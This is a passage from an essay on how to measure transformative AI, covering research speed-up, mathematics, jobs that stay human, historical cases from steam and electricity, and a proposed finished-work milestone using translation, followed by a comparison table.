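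A much earlier signal could come from AI companies themselves. If AI speeds up AI research, better systems should arrive sooner, and the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 relies mainly on an estimate of this effect. The speed-up depends on how much of the work AI helps with. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, research as a whole becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

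If AI does 60 percent of research work five times as fast, research as a whole goes about 1.9 times as fast. Even if AI did that 60 percent instantly, research would go only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40 percent would take as long as before. A laboratory could therefore make about two years' progress in one year without any researcher losing their job.

Nobody can observe how fast the same laboratory would have worked without AI, so these estimates depend on staff surveys, small experiments and judgement. Faster programming helps less if experiments have to wait for computers. The companies hold most of the data and have an interest in how fast people believe they are moving, so outsiders would find it hard to agree on whether research had become twice as fast.

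### Mathematics as a miss

Mathematics is the clearest recent case of a major AI advance that occupation counts did not register, because mathematicians remain employed. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 settled one of the most famous questions in the subject. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research-level problems. The model had already helped to solve long-open problems before it achieved that score.

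The proof is too recent to show up in employment figures, and it might not show up later either. US statistics classify most university mathematicians as teachers, and teaching is a large part of what universities pay them for. They also choose problems, supervise students and explain results. Even if AI proved every theorem from now on, the number of people in that category could stay the same.

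*Toward Better AI Milestones* proposed testing whether a general AI system, not one built for a single purpose, could produce new theorems good enough for a competitive journal. This test would have detected the change. One such result might be luck, but the essay counted several across different fields as strong evidence that AI had crossed an important threshold. The Riemann proof and the refutation of a central conjecture about computation came within about a month of each other, so there is a good case that AI has passed the test.

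It is less certain that the count missed anything transformative. Proving theorems is valuable, but it has not changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, and ability in mathematics does not carry over evenly to other work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored a record 170 in mathematics on an index that combines many tests, but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Mathematics shows that an occupation count can miss a very large gain in capability. Whether it would also miss a transformed economy depends on how many occupations would still employ people in that economy.

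### Jobs that stay human because people want a person

Quite a few occupations might survive even if machines could do every kind of work better than people, because some buyers would still want a person and some laws would still require one. Parishioners may not accept a sermon from a machine, however good it is, and a memoir needs someone who lived the life it describes. Voters may insist on human judges and legislators because they want people to make decisions about people. AI Impacts left this kind of work out of its questions about full automation for the same reason.

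A job of this sort can survive even if AI takes most of its market. Suppose AI therapy is so cheap that people have ten times as many sessions as before, and AI provides 90 percent of them. Human therapists would still provide the same number of sessions, so the profession would look unaffected in employment data even though AI provided most therapy.

Preferences can change, however. People once refused to ride in elevators without an operator, but most got used to it within a few years. A dislike of AI therapists or teachers could also fade as people try them, especially if a human costs many times as much. Some people would probably pay extra for a human, as they do for handmade furniture, but the job might employ a small fraction of the people it does today.

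Cost could protect other jobs for longer than preference does. A machine that repairs violins would be expensive to develop and have a very small market, so people might still repair violins after robots had taken over warehouses. Jobs surviving for either reason would not be evidence that AI was weak. Waiting for the last occupation to disappear is therefore pointless as a test of transformative AI, and even waiting for the first few could mislead if they happen to be jobs that people strongly prefer humans to do or that have tiny markets.

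### Steam, electricity and false alarms

Few broad occupations disappeared when steam power and electricity spread, and those that did usually disappeared late. This suggests that lost occupations are a poor sign of economic transformation.

Britain's hand-loom weavers are the best-known case. James Watt's improved steam engine came into commercial use in 1776, but the number of hand-loom weavers in the cotton industry kept growing for decades because machine spinning had made yarn cheap and plentiful. By the usual estimates, there were about 240,000 in the 1820s, about 40,000 in 1850 and only a few thousand in the early 1860s. Their number had therefore fallen by 90 percent at some point in the 1850s, roughly 75 years after Watt's engine. By then railways connected most large British towns, so the importance of steam was already obvious. A census with one code for all weavers would have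 recorded no loss, since people still tended the power looms.

Electricity took a similar course. New York's first central power station opened in 1882, but it took until around 1920 for electric motors to supply about half of the power in American factories. Electric street lighting gradually ended the work of lamplighters, but electric elevators and telephone exchanges needed more and more operators, whom later machines replaced. Someone counting lost occupations in 1920 would have found very few, even though electricity was already changing factories and homes.

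Atkinson and Wu's measure of churn did better, since it was very high between 1850 and 1870, when railways and steam-powered factories were spreading across the United States. But it remained high for much of the next century, so it could not have shown precisely when any one transformation happened.

The indicator has also given false alarms. Elevator operators lost their occupation to simple machines that had nothing to do with AI. Requiring automation to be the main cause excludes the boardinghouse keepers but not the elevator operators. The computer did not eliminate any occupation on Bessen's count, so someone watching only for lost occupations would have paid more attention to the elevator than to the computer.

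### A milestone based on finished work

An occupational milestone could avoid several of these problems by counting finished work instead of workers. *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a suggestion along these lines from David Glazer. Open-source software projects keep public lists of problems to fix. The share of open problems that AI could solve will always look small, because people use AI to clear the ones it can handle. Glazer proposed counting the share of solved problems that AI had solved without human help. The same idea could apply to an occupation such as translation:

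> In a calendar year, AI completes at least 90 percent of the written translation that US customers buy, without a person translating, correcting or approving the individual text. The calculation uses the mix of work that customers bought from human translators in 2025 and excludes any work for which a law, court or licensing body requires a person.

"No person" includes the customer's own staff, because corrections could otherwise shift to them and look like automation. Someone may still decide what to translate and check occasional samples for quality, since these tasks count as supervision rather than as part of the job. The exception for legal rules keeps certified court documents from lowering the figure for reasons unrelated to AI. There is no exception for readers who prefer a human translator for novels, which is one reason to set the threshold at 90 percent rather than 100.

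The fixed mix of work matters because AI makes translation so cheap. Suppose customers used to buy 100 million words a year from people and still do, but now also buy 900 million words of machine translation that nobody would have paid a person for. AI would have 90 percent of the market without having replaced anyone. With weights from 2025, the measure is:

A = Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of 2025 spending that went on each kind of translation, and sᵢ is the share of that kind that AI now completes alone. In an invented example, manuals make up half of spending, contracts 30 percent and advertising 20 percent, and AI completes 95, 40 and 60 percent of them alone. A is then 71.5 percent, which is well short of the milestone even though AI translates nearly all manuals alone.

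An independent auditor could check a random sample of translation jobs each year. With 1,000 jobs and a result near 90 percent, the margin of error would be about two percentage points before allowing for the weights. It would be harder to persuade translation companies to show how they produced each text, because many charge more for work that a person has checked.

This milestone would still come later than the AI it requires, because customers have to trust a system before they stop checking its work. But it could be reached before translators retire or a statistical office revises its codes. Translation alone would be a weak sign of transformative AI, because software has long been able to do part of it. Reaching the same threshold within a few years in customer service, bookkeeping and several other unrelated occupations would be much stronger evidence.

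The table compares these measures on the five tests for a good indicator.

| Measure | Can people agree on the result? | Does it track capability? | Is it early? | Can people forecast it? | Main false alarm or miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination of an occupation | Only with fixed codes and a judge of the cause | Weakly | No | Almost no record to learn from | Counted the elevator, missed the computer |
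| Remote Labor Index | Yes, with human judges | Yes, for self-contained digital projects | Yes | Too new to know | Misses physical work and contact with clients |
| GDPval | Mostly | Yes, for tidy office tasks | Yes | Too new to know | High scores without automation |
| *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* | Mostly, though ratings are subjective | Yes, for text | Yes | Fairly steady trend so far | Counts barely sufficient work as success |
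| METR time horizon | Yes, for a fixed set of tasks | Yes, mainly in software | Yes | Fairly steady trend so far | Long horizons that do not carry over to other work |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | Depends on a few employees' standards | Yes, for one workplace | Yes | Ho's dates are still open | Results that do not apply elsewhere |
| Growth and labour share | Yes, after revisions | Weakly | No | Poorly | Investment booms and changes in market power |
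| Speed-up of AI research | No, since companies hold the data | Partly | Very | Disputed | Overestimates by staff |
| Finished work with no human intervention | Yes, if companies allow audits | Better than employment does | Earlier than job losses | Untested | One easy occupation passing alone |
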